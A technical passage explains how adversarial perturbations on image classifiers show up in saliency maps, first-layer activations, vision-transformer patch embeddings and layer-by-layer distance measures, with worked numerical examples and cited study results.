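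The judgment on guided backpropagation is not final. Gu and Tresp found that its maps for two classes cover almost the same pixels but differ in brightness. In images containing several kinds of object, the relative difference in average brightness between two classes' maps ranged from 0 to 0.8. Scaling each map to its own maximum, as is usual, hides this difference.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises the more basic objection that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. When an image contains one main object, a map of its edges and a map of the evidence for its class look alike. The paper therefore used images with more than one object and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, because their maps marked the object that determined the label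 and differed visibly from those of a random network.

Passing the test shows that a heatmap depends on the weights, which is a modest requirement. The four-pixel classifier's saliency map would pass easily, even though it did not change when FGSM flipped the label.

### Moving the map without changing the label

Ghorbani and colleagues turned the usual attack around. They searched for a perturbation δ that changes the heatmap as much as possible while the predicted label stays the same:

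$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted label}.$$

Here $I(x)$ is the heatmap and $D$ measures how much it has changed. The attack has three versions, each with a different $D$. One reduces the importance of the brightest pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third gathers brightness in a region the attacker chooses.

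The search takes 300 small gradient-sign steps, like PGD, but it needs the gradient of a gradient. In a ReLU network that second gradient is zero almost everywhere, because the slopes are constant within each linear region. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation to compute the steps, then tested the result on the original network.

On 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had labelled correctly, these attacks changed the heatmaps much more than random signs did. The labels stayed the same and the confidence hardly changed. In one photograph of a trailer truck, a perturbation of 8 steps out of 255 moved the bright area from the truck to a cloud above it, but the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one, was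 the hardest to manipulate, though the attacks could still change its maps.

A heatmap can thus move from the object to the background while the network's answer and confidence stay almost the same. The network made no mistake on the truck, but if the label had changed, anyone comparing the two maps would naturally have taken the move as the cause.

Ghorbani and colleagues also compared the direction that changes the saliency map fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest. Across 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two tended to be nearly perpendicular. FGSM takes its direction from the loss, so any change it causes in a saliency map is a side effect. The change can still be large, because even perturbations with random signs alter these maps a great deal.

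### Networks trained to give misleading heatmaps

Changing the network instead of the image can also separate the heatmap from the decision. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, trained networks to produce heatmaps that highlight the border of the image, whatever the image contains. The training penalised any difference between the network's heatmap and a fixed target. For a 7×7 map, the target was bright around the edge and dark in the centre.

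They tried this on a seven-class task in which a network must tell real irises from printouts, patterned contact lenses and other fakes. Networks trained towards maps that people had drawn scored 0.9723, and those trained towards the border scored 0.9766, so the networks with misleading heatmaps were no less accurate.

The two-location network from the discussion of Grad-CAM shows how this is possible. On the clean image, its maps were (2, 0.2) for class A and (0.2, 1) for class B. Suppose training adds a channel that contributes 5 to both classes at the right-hand location. The maps become (2, 5.2) and (0.2, 6), and the logits rise from 2.2 and 1.2 to 7.2 and 6.2. Class A still leads by 1, so the softmax probabilities don't change. But A's map now peaks at the right-hand location, which contributes nothing to A's lead over B.

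Subtracting B's map from A's gives (1.8, −0.8) both before and after the change, because the added 5 cancels out. DiffGradCAM uses the same idea, replacing the class's logit in the Grad-CAM formula with that logit minus a summary of all the others, such as their mean or maximum.

Piland and colleagues fine-tuned four ImageNet networks for one epoch towards the border target and measured how much each kind of heatmap changed. The table gives the mean squared difference between maps from the original and fine-tuned networks, with every map scaled to the range 0 to 1.

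| Network | Grad-CAM | DiffGradCAM, mean of other logits |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.1019 | 0.0460 |
| ResNet | 0.2318 | 0.0567 |
| Inception | 0.2549 | 0.0402 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.1109 | 0.1153 |

Subtracting the mean reduced the movement by more than half in three of the networks but did not reduce it in ConvNeXt. The measure is limited because a heatmap that stays the same after fine-tuning could have been wrong from the start.

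An ordinary classifier has had no such training, so these results don't mean that its Grad-CAM maps are misleading. On the original networks, subtracting the mean changed the maps by less than 0.001. When Piland and colleagues instead subtracted the highest competing logit, the maps differed from ordinary Grad-CAM by 0.031 to 0.094. After a successful FGSM attack, people usually want to know why one particular class overtook another. Subtracting a single rival's logit comes closer to showing this, and ordinary Grad-CAM can produce a noticeably different map.

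### Reasons to keep using heatmaps

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the network, since each saliency map is accurate for its own image. They don't regard heatmaps as meaningless. On this reading, a before-and-after comparison is informative about how the network's sensitivity varies around an image, but it is a mistake to treat it as a record of what the network relied on.

Heatmaps also do better than chance at finding pixels that matter, according to tests that remove the marked pixels and check whether accuracy falls. Scores vary with the heatmap method. In Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 0.20 with plain gradients and 0.42 with integrated gradients. A higher score means the marked pixels affected the prediction more.

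In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) show Grad-CAM maps as illustrations, then remove the region in question to see how the prediction changes. The same check suits FGSM, with the heatmap used to choose which region to test. If the heatmap moves from a dog to the grass, one can restore the original pixels in the grass and leave the rest of the attacked image alone. If the correct label returns, and restoring an equally large area elsewhere doesn't bring it back, the perturbation in the grass contributed to the mistake.

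### Why adversarially trained networks have sparser saliency maps

Saliency maps of ordinary networks are speckled all over, while those of adversarially trained networks tend to have a few bright pixels on a dark background. Researchers have known this since about 2019. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation that follows from the max norm.

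Because FGSM's predicted effect grows with the sum of the slopes' sizes, a network that trains on attacked images benefits from keeping this sum small, and the cheapest way to do so is often to rely on fewer pixels. Suppose a linear classifier must give a logit of 2 to an image with pixel values (1, 0.5). Two possible sets of weights are:

| Weights | Logit | Drop under a max-norm attack, ε = 0.1 | Drop under a Euclidean attack, ε = 0.1 |
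|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | 2 | 0.240 | 0.179 |

Training against the max-norm attack favours the first set, which ignores one pixel, while training against the Euclidean attack favours the second, which uses both.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. Their training objective adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One measures how much the output can change within ε of each training image, and the other discourages large weights. They let the number of images and hidden units grow without limit while both penalties shrink at matched rates. The trained networks then approach (strictly, some subsequence of them does) a classifier $f$ with the lowest achievable loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest value of

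$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 + \alpha\,[f],$$

where the first term is the average sum of the slopes' sizes, $[f]$ measures the complexity of the network, and α is the limiting ratio of the two penalties. A penalty on a sum of absolute values is a standard way to make many entries zero.

The theorem's objective matches standard adversarial training exactly only for certain losses, and the theorem requires a weight penalty comparable in strength to the adversarial one. It also doesn't cover deep networks, so Lunk and colleagues checked the prediction on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 with ImageNet. Networks trained at a larger ε had smaller sums of slopes, and more of their slopes fell below a fixed threshold. Shrinking the whole gradient would also push more slopes below the threshold, but a measure of sparsity that ignores the gradient's overall size rose too. Neither weight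 decay nor training on Euclidean attacks raised that measure. The sparse maps therefore come at least partly from the shape of the limit on the attack, so sparsity alone is not evidence that the network has learned to rely on the right object.

Bhusal and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). The Gini index in the next table is 0 if every pixel is equally bright and approaches 1 if all the brightness is in a few pixels. The instability score compares the change in the heatmap with the change in the logits when a small perturbation doesn't change the label; lower is better. The third kind of training adds a layer that blurs an early set of feature maps.

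| Images | Training | Gini index | Instability | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.54 | 11.03 | 89.9% | 9.5% |
| | Adversarial | 0.74 | 13.12 | 79.9% | 67.7% |
| | Adversarial, blurred | 0.73 | 11.77 | 80.3% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.49 | 2.33 | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| | Adversarial | 0.68 | 2.55 | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| | Adversarial, blurred | 0.67 | 2.54 | 80.8% | 53.9% |
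| ImageNette | Ordinary | 0.51 | 2.74 | 96.3% | 1.6% |
| | Adversarial | 0.53 | 2.88 | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| | Adversarial, blurred | 0.54 | 2.77 | 66.6% | 13.5% |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in all three cases, but only slightly for ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues used a training ε of 1/255 for ImageNette and 0.1 for the other two. The smaller effect fits the finding that sparsity rises with the training ε, but the images and networks also differed, so ε may not be the only reason.

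When Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise that left the label unchanged, the heatmaps of adversarially trained networks kept more of their structure than those of ordinary networks, but they were less stable relative to the change in the logits. Blurring the feature maps recovered over half of this lost stability for Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none for CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network should therefore give a lower noise baseline in a before-and-after comparison, but its heatmap can still change noticeably when its logits barely do.

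Bhusal and colleagues also showed the maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated from 1 to 5 how much each map made them trust the classification. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with blurring. When the students chose the most comprehensible of the three maps, 58% picked the blurred version and 15% the ordinary one. These ratings measure how convincing the maps look. The students did not have to tell correct classifications from mistakes, so the ratings don't show whether a clearer map helps people notice a wrong label.

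## Reading the first layer's activations

Unlike a heatmap, the first layer's activations are computed without choosing a class or taking a gradient. Before the ReLU, the change an attack causes in them can be calculated exactly from the perturbation and the layer's weights, so one can predict how the clean and attacked activations should differ.

### The filter applied to the perturbation

At each position, a filter with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ computes

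$$a_{ij}(x) = b + \sum_{m,n,c} w_{mnc}\,x_{i+m,\,j+n,\,c},$$

where $m$ and $n$ run over the filter's rows and columns and $c$ over the colour channels. Adding η to the image and subtracting the clean activation cancels $b$ and every term that contains $x$:

$$a_{ij}(x+\eta) - a_{ij}(x) = \sum_{m,n,c} w_{mnc}\,\eta_{i+m,\,j+n,\,c}.$$

The change is the filter's output when its input is the perturbation alone. Since no entry of η exceeds ε in size, the change can't exceed

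$$\varepsilon \sum_{m,n,c} |w_{mnc}|.$$

It reaches that limit only if every sign in the patch matches the sign of its weight, or if every sign opposes it.

Two common operations rescale the result. Dividing the pixels by a standard deviation σ before the first layer also divides the perturbation by σ. Many networks also follow the convolution with batch normalisation, which in evaluation mode multiplies each feature map by one fixed number and adds another. The multiplier scales the change in activations, while the added number doesn't affect it. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that the mean and standard deviation used to normalise the input can affect accuracy as well. Transformers from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, performed poorly under Gaussian noise with their usual values and better with a different pair.

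### A vertical-edge filter at ε = 8/255

The filter

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

subtracts the left column of a 3×3 patch from the right column. On a grey image with values from 0 to 1, a patch that is black on the left and white on the right gives a response of 3, the reverse gives −3, and a uniform patch gives 0.

The absolute weights add up to 6, so an attack with ε = 8/255 (0.0314) can change the response by at most 6 × 0.0314, or 0.188. With random signs, the six contributions partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the change is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, 0.0314 × √6, or 0.077.

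Random signs still reach the limit quite often with a filter this small. In 2 of the 64 possible combinations, all six signs match the signs of the weights or all six oppose them. A 224×224 grey image has 49,284 positions for the filter, so random signs would change the activation by the full 0.188 at about 1,540 of them.

The arrangement of the signs matters as much as ε. Suppose the perturbation consists of vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternately +ε and −ε. The left and right columns of every patch then have opposite signs, and the response changes by 0.188 at every position, up at some and down at others. If the stripes are one pixel wide, the two columns always have the same sign and the response doesn't change anywhere. Both perturbations have the same max norm and Euclidean length. FGSM picks its signs to raise the loss, which depends on all the filters together, so its effect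 on any one filter usually lies between these extremes.

### Flat backgrounds and the ReLU

The edge filter's clean response is zero in a patch of uniform sky, so the attacked map shows only the perturbation there. At a full black-to-white edge, the largest possible change raises the response by 6%, from 3 to 3.188, which is hard to see. The attacked map therefore looks speckled in the sky and unchanged along the outline of the object, even if the activations changed by the same amount in both places. The speckling doesn't mean that the attack targeted the background.

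The ReLU then hides some changes and lets others through:

| Patch | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Black-to-white edge | 3 → 3.188 | 3 → 3.188 |
| Flat, upward change | 0 → 0.188 | 0 → 0.188 |
| Flat, downward change | 0 → −0.188 | 0 → 0 |
| Faint white-to-black edge | −0.1 → 0.088 | 0 → 0.088 |
| White-to-black edge | −3 → −2.812 | 0 → 0 |

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* that noise with a zero average in the pixels still averages zero after a linear layer. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so when the perturbation's signs are random, the edge filter's average output in a flat region rises from 0 to about 0.03. Because random noise also brightens the background, a brighter background in the attacked map is not evidence of an attack.

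Adversarial training can lead a network to use the ReLU to block some of the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues inspected their attack-resistant MNIST networks and found that each used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, and that each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter only rescales the image, so after the bias and the ReLU its output is ReLU(α*x* − β). Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5, and the attack can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.3. A black pixel can rise only to 0.3, so its output stays at zero and the background looks identical before and after the attack. A white pixel can drop to 0.7, which lowers its output from 0.5 to 0.2.

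Building such thresholds in by hand has given mixed results. Mądry and colleagues tried to copy the methods their trained networks had learned, without using adversarial training, but PGD fooled the copies on every test image. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) replaced the first layer of MNIST networks with two fixed channels, ReLU(*x* − ε) and ReLU(*x* − (1 − ε)). After this change, the networks needed far fewer training images to become robust. The thresholds may also mask gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a network with these filters resisted gradient attacks but did poorly against attacks that use only the network's predicted labels. An unchanged background in the first-layer map is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust.

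Networks that classify colour images learn something similar. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared 71 attack-resistant networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. Almost all the resistant networks had many first-layer filters that add up the colour channels at a single pixel and ignore its neighbours. For one CIFAR-10 network, they subtracted the clean activations of several such filters from the attacked ones. The difference was zero across whole regions, such as the cat or the background, and these regions varied between filters. This is good evidence of what the filters do to one image, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute to the network's robustness.

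### How far an attack can exceed noise at one unit

As with a whole logit, the ratio of the aligned change to the typical random one has an upper limit, which depends on the number of weights $n$:

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sum|w|}{\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w^2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{n}.$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal only when all the weights have the same size. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so the limit is 5.2. The 7×7 filters at the start of ImageNet ResNets have 147 weights and a limit of 12.1. The edge filter reaches only 2.4, because three of its nine weights are zero. For a logit that depends on a 224×224 photograph, the limit was 388.

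FGSM can't come close to the limit everywhere, because neighbouring patches share pixels and different filters need different signs at the same pixel. Its first-layer changes are therefore often about as large as those from random signs, although only FGSM reliably changes the label. You can't tell an attack from random noise just because the first-layer map looks noisy.

### A procedure for comparing first-layer maps

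The comparison needs three versions of the image: the original, the attacked one and the random-sign control.

```
z_clean  = conv1(normalise(x))
z_attack = conv1(normalise(x_adv))
z_random = conv1(normalise(x_rand))

d_attack = z_attack - z_clean
d_random = z_random - z_clean

level_attack = norm(d_attack) / norm(z_clean)
level_random = norm(d_random) / norm(z_clean)
```

The formula for the change provides a test of this code. Applying the filters, without their constants, to the difference between the two normalised images must reproduce `d_attack` up to rounding error. A mismatch usually means that the stored activations come from after the ReLU. Some software lets the ReLU overwrite its input to save memory, so copying the activations right after the convolution is safest.

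As with heatmaps, the three maps should use the same settings, including the same filter and colour scale. The two difference maps share a much narrower scale, since a change of 0.188 would be almost invisible on a scale that runs to 3. Both scales need separate colours for positive and negative values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows why with red and blue first-layer maps of a perturbed bird photograph. Three filters followed the bird's outline but had negative values in the lower part of the image, where the noise was concentrated. After a ReLU, that part of their maps would have been black.

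The last two lines of the code compute the relative perturbation level,

$$\frac{\|a(x') - a(x)\|_2}{\|a(x)\|_2}.$$

Suppose the edge filter takes ten positions along a row that crosses one sharp edge. The clean response is 3 at two of them and 0 at the other eight, which gives a Euclidean length of 4.24. If each position changes by 0.077, the change has a length of 0.243, and the relative level is 5.7%. A row with more edges would have a lower level under the same perturbation, and for a row with no edges the level is undefined because the denominator is zero. It is therefore more useful to compare the attack with the control on the same image. A large constant $b$ inflates the denominator, so the level depends on whether one includes it.

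### A first layer designed to remove the perturbation

In *First line of defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024) changed only the first layer of several networks and trained most of them on clean images. They enlarged the filters from 3×3 to 15×15, used 256 of them (up from 16 in ResNet-20), and added max pooling, which replaces each activation with the largest in a 5×5 neighbourhood. They expected the larger filters to average out the perturbation and the extra filters to preserve detail that pooling would otherwise lose.

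On CIFAR-10, the new first layer lowered ResNet-20's clean accuracy from 91.21% to 83.34% and raised its accuracy under weak attacks:

| ε | FGSM, original | FGSM, new first layer | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, new first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 43.10% | 60.00% | 11.40% | 55.23% |
| 2/255 | 29.00% | 40.18% | 0.06% | 27.12% |
| 4/255 | 20.72% | 21.83% | 0.00% | 2.97% |

At 8/255, the usual ε for CIFAR-10, the new network's accuracy was 12.35% under FGSM and 0% under AutoAttack. There is a slight hint of gradient masking, because at 1/255 FGSM fooled the network marginally more often than PGD, which left its accuracy at 60.23%.

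The study's best-known pictures show first-layer maps of ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. Suresh and colleagues raised ε to 16/255 to make the noise visible. The original network's maps were much noisier for the attacked image than for the clean one, while the new network's maps looked nearly the same for both. The researchers chose some of the maps because those maps illustrated the effect best, although for another image they show the first 16 filters.

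This network's first-layer maps are much cleaner, but its accuracy under attack rose only a little. At ε = 1/255, the new first layer raised accuracy from 34.07% to 35.64% under FGSM and from 24.08% to 28.08% under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.98%. Part of the cleaner look may come from the pooling, which takes the largest of 25 neighbouring activations. This removes speckle, but it can also raise a whole flat region by a similar amount, which is easy to miss by eye.

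Suresh and colleagues also measured the noise numerically, dividing the largest pixel value of the input by the typical change in the activations. After the first residual block, the original ResNet-20 scored 22.66 and the new one 89.92, where higher means less noise. But this measure doesn't adjust for the size of the clean activations, so a layer that divided all its outputs by ten would score ten times higher without removing any noise. The relative perturbation level avoids this problem.

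The tests of each change on its own are more informative. Against PGD at ε = 1/255, the original network scored 27.22%. Max pooling alone raised this to 45.37%, larger filters alone to 45.54%, and extra filters alone to 29.91%. All three together raised it to 59.93%.

Another set of pictures splits the noise into spatial frequencies. High frequencies are patterns that change from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies vary slowly across the image. These pictures used 40-step PGD at ε = 4/255, while the feature maps used 16/255. The original network's first layer passed on strong high-frequency noise, while the new layer's output contained little but the lowest frequencies. Two details weaken the case that the new layer filtered out the attack. First, the perturbation PGD found for the new network was already concentrated at low frequencies before it entered the layer. Second, Gaussian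 noise, which has no pattern of its own, also produced strong high frequencies in the original first layer's output. Edge filters pass on rapid changes from any source, so a high-frequency pattern in the first layer doesn't identify an attack either.

On ImageNet, the new first layer gave no useful robustness without adversarial training. A model that combined the layer with training on single-step attacks reached 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.32% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from earlier work.

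The length of training may also affect how much noise the first layers let through. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared networks' features for clean images with their features for images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage rather than attacks. In the earliest layers of a ResNet-18, the two sets of features became less similar as training went on. Freezing the early layers of a ResNet-50 partway through training raised its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 39.2% to 42.5%. Differences between two networks' first-layer activations could therefore reflect how long each one trained.

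### Stickers leave a visible spike

The first layer shows an attack much more clearly when the attack is large and local. In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) used a small network that recognises 18 kinds of traffic sign to study an attack that puts black and white stickers on stop signs. The first-layer maps had spikes exactly where the stickers were. The stickers show up more clearly than FGSM because the edge filter's response to the border between a black sticker and a white surface is 3, which is 16 times the most that FGSM can add at ε = 8/255.

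Because the spikes stand out from their surroundings, blurring can suppress them. Raju and Lipasti made stickers that fooled the original network on 90% of 40 stop-sign images, then tried the same images on versions with a blur:

| Blur | Accuracy on clean signs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 5×5, on the image | 100% | 67.5% |
| 3×3, on the first-layer maps | 100% | 65% |
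| 5×5, on the first-layer maps | 87.5% | 17.5% |

These attackers didn't know about the blur. Raju and Lipasti also trained a network to keep neighbouring first-layer activations similar, and attacked it with full knowledge of the defence. Even with the target class that worked best, the stickers succeeded on only 20% of the images.

None of this helped against an attack that changes every pixel. PGD at ε = 8/255 fooled every version of the network on all the images. The perturbation is spread over the whole image, so there is no isolated spike to smooth away.

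### Patch embeddings in vision transformers

The first layer of a vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16×16 pixels, instead of sliding a filter across it. The layer multiplies the 768 colour values in each square by a table of weights to get a list of numbers called a patch embedding. No ReLU follows, so the formula for the change holds exactly for the layer's whole output. Each number in the embedding has 768 weights, so an aligned perturbation can change it up to 28 times as much as a perturbation with random signs.

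Some perturbations do not change this layer's activations, just as the one-pixel stripes did not change the edge filter's output. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, counted the independent directions in which a patch can change without affecting its embedding. ViT-tiny, which compresses each patch's 768 values into 192, has 576 such directions, ViT-base has 2, and ViT-large has none. A perturbation confined to these directions cannot change the label, however large it is, because every later layer receives the same numbers as before.

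In ViT-tiny, on average three quarters of a random-sign perturbation's squared length lies in these invisible directions. The input gradient has no component in them, because moving the image along them doesn't change the loss. Taking the gradient's signs introduces some, but no more than about 36% of the FGSM perturbation's squared length if the gradient values in a patch follow a bell curve. A transformer that compresses its patches this much should therefore respond more to FGSM than to random signs even in the first layer, although nobody seems to have measured the difference.

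Adversarial training changes the patch embedding considerably. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with a version fine-tuned on attacked images, and found that the fine-tuned version's patch embedding weights had shifted towards low frequencies. When they moved only the fine-tuned patch embedding into ordinary CLIP, accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 rose from 0% to 55.0% on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. Moving the attention component of the first transformer block as well raised it to 80.7%.

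The shift towards low frequencies fits a result from *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026). Gaussian noise at 4/255 hardly changed CLIP's features, whereas the features of attacked images changed abruptly once the middle and high frequencies were removed. But the size of the gain that Nie and colleagues report is open to doubt, because their fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy barely fell when ε quadrupled, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Averaged over 16 datasets, its accuracy under PGD was 54.5% at ε = 1/255 and 53.7% at 4/255.

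In an ordinary transformer, the first few blocks may show little sign of a successful attack. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) altered 500 images so that ViT-base would represent each one almost as it represents an unrelated image. In the first three blocks, 80–100% of the patch embeddings still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean versions.

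## How the change grows through the later layers

To flip a label, an attack has to change the order of the logits, even if it barely changes the first layer's activations. The change must therefore grow relative to the activations somewhere between the first layer and the last. Researchers look for where this happens by running the clean and attacked images through the same network and comparing the activations at each layer. Of two early comparisons, one found a steady rise and the other found a sudden jump in the last layer. Much of this difference comes from how they scaled their distances.

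### The relative perturbation level, layer by layer

With $f_l(x)$ for the list of all activations at layer $l$, the relative perturbation level from the first-layer comparison becomes

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1}.$$

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) uses this version, which adds up absolute values, whereas the first-layer calculation used Euclidean lengths.

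The change grows relative to the clean signal if a layer passes on a larger fraction of the change than of the signal. Suppose a unit has weights of 1 and −1 and clean inputs of 1 and 0.9, so its output is 0.1. An attack that raises the first input by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05 doubles the output to 0.2. The inputs changed by about 5% of their total, but the output changed by 100%, because the clean inputs mostly cancelled while the changes added. If both inputs had risen by 0.05, the output would have stayed the same. Random noise produces both cases equally often, but an attack computed from the gradient favours changes that affect the loss.

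Liao and colleagues measured the level of change in Inception v3 on 30 ImageNet photographs, using a four-step version of FGSM at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. At the top layer, the level was far higher for the attacked images than for images with Gaussian noise. They call this the error amplification effect.

They discovered this growth because a denoiser had failed. They had trained a network to remove perturbations by matching each attacked image to its clean original as closely as possible, pixel by pixel. They tried two designs, an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer, and a U-net, which adds shortcuts around that layer to preserve detail. The table shows the results at ε = 16 for attacks computed on Inception v3.

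| Denoiser | Pixel difference from the clean image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The U-net removed over 60% of the pixel difference and gained nothing. The autoencoder left more than twice as much difference and did far better, though it also cut accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%. When Liao and colleagues followed the U-net's images through Inception v3, the small remaining perturbation grew with each stage and ended close to the level of the untreated attack. (Their graph labels this curve "PGD", which there means "pixel guided denoiser" and has nothing to do with projected gradient descent.)

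The U-net did help against transfer attacks. On images attacked with a different network, Inception v4, it cut the pixel difference by a similar amount, from 0.0451 to 0.0181, and accuracy rose from 41.0% to 55.7%. The size of the remaining perturbation is therefore a poor guide to its effect, because a remnant of a perturbation made for this network does more harm than an equally large remnant of one made for another.

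Liao and colleagues then trained the U-net to match the clean image's logits instead of its pixels, and accuracy at ε = 16 rose to 69.2%. The new denoiser's images differed more from the clean images than the attacked images did, but their perturbation level at the last layer was close to that of Gaussian noise. Accuracy therefore improved as the last-layer difference shrank, even though the pixel difference grew.

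Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attackers in these tests did not know about the denoiser, so the 69.2% does not measure robustness. Their competition entry, which used a similar denoiser, later scored 0.04% in a test that Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. That test allowed perturbations of 32 steps and counted an image as correct only if the classifier withstood five different attacks.

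### A jump in the last layer

In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) compared clean and attacked activations in five convolutional networks, averaging over 1,000 training images from TinyImageNet. At each layer, they divided the Euclidean distance between the two sets of activations by that layer's number of activations. This normalized distance stayed small through all the convolutional layers, then rose sharply in the last fully connected layer, which computes the logits.

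They also measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity and so compares only directions. It showed almost the opposite pattern. The direction of the activations changed during the convolutional layers, steadily in some networks and with ups and downs in others, and the distance then fell almost to zero at the logits. The exception was ResNet V2-50, whose cosine distance rose in the last layer and whose Euclidean distance stayed lower than in the other networks.

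Two follow-up tests on DenseNet-201 make the jump look less important. Replacing the last layer with a convolution didn't remove the jump, so the type of layer doesn't cause it. Adding a function that shrinks negative logits to a quarter of their size reduced the Euclidean distance and increased the cosine distance, much as in ResNet V2-50, but accuracy on the more heavily perturbed FGSM images only fell from 32.0% to 30.7%. The distances in the last layer can therefore change a lot with little effect on how well the attack works.

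### How the choice of scale produces the disagreement

If each of a layer's $n$ activations changes by δ, the Euclidean distance is $\delta\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by $n$ leaves $\delta/\sqrt{n}$, so a large layer gets a lower score than a small one even when each activation changes by the same amount. The logits are usually the smallest layer in the network.

The next table applies both measures to an invented network. Within each layer, all activations have the same size and change by the same amount.

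| Layer | Activations | Clean size of each | Change in each | Relative level | Distance divided by *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.00005 |
| Middle convolution | 250,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| Last convolution | 40,000 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 20% | 0.0002 |
| Logits | 100 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.2 |

The relative level doubles at every step. The other measure doubles twice and then rises a thousandfold at the logits, so the convolutional layers would lie flat along the bottom of a graph. A factor of 20 comes from there being fewer activations, and a factor of 50 from each activation changing more. But the clean logits are also 25 times as large as the activations before them, and the relative level accounts for this.

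Part of the jump Yoon and colleagues measured comes from layer size. In a standard VGG-19, the layer before the logits has 4,096 activations, while TinyImageNet's 200 classes give 200 logits. That drop in size alone multiplies the score by 4.5. The rest probably comes from large logits. Yoon and colleagues trained all five networks to over 99% accuracy on the training set and measured the distances on images from that set, where the logits are likely to be furthest apart. They suggest that overconfidence inflates the distance in the last layer.

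The near-zero cosine distance at the logits is also misleading. If two logits change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the cosine distance is 1. If they change from (10, 9) to (9, 10), it is 0.006. Softmax gives the same probabilities for (10, 9) as for (1, 0), and for (9, 10) as for (0, 1), so the label flips in both cases. When all the logits share a large offset, the cosine distance can be near zero even though the label changes.

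The two studies also used different attacks. Liao and colleagues used the full ε of 16 and computed the perturbation on a group of networks that included the one they measured. Yoon and colleagues computed theirs on a ResNet-18 and stopped as soon as a chosen network, either ResNet-18 itself or Inception-ResNet V2, misclassified the image. The five networks they studied still classified 91–99% of the images correctly on the weaker of the two FGSM sets, and 93–95% on a set made with a momentum version of the attack, so the averages for those sets mostly describe failed attacks. The strongly perturbed sets gave larger distances, but Yoon and colleagues had no random-noise baseline, so some of the jump might appear for any small change to the image.

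Liao and colleagues' measure is not neutral either, because it depends on how active the layer is, as the first-layer example showed. A random-sign control removes the need to choose between the measures. Dividing the attacked image's distance by the control's distance at each layer cancels any factor that depends only on the layer and the clean image, such as the number of activations or their size. If random signs changed each logit in the invented network by 0.2, the ratio at the logits would be 10 by either measure.

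### Feature maps that light up in the wrong places

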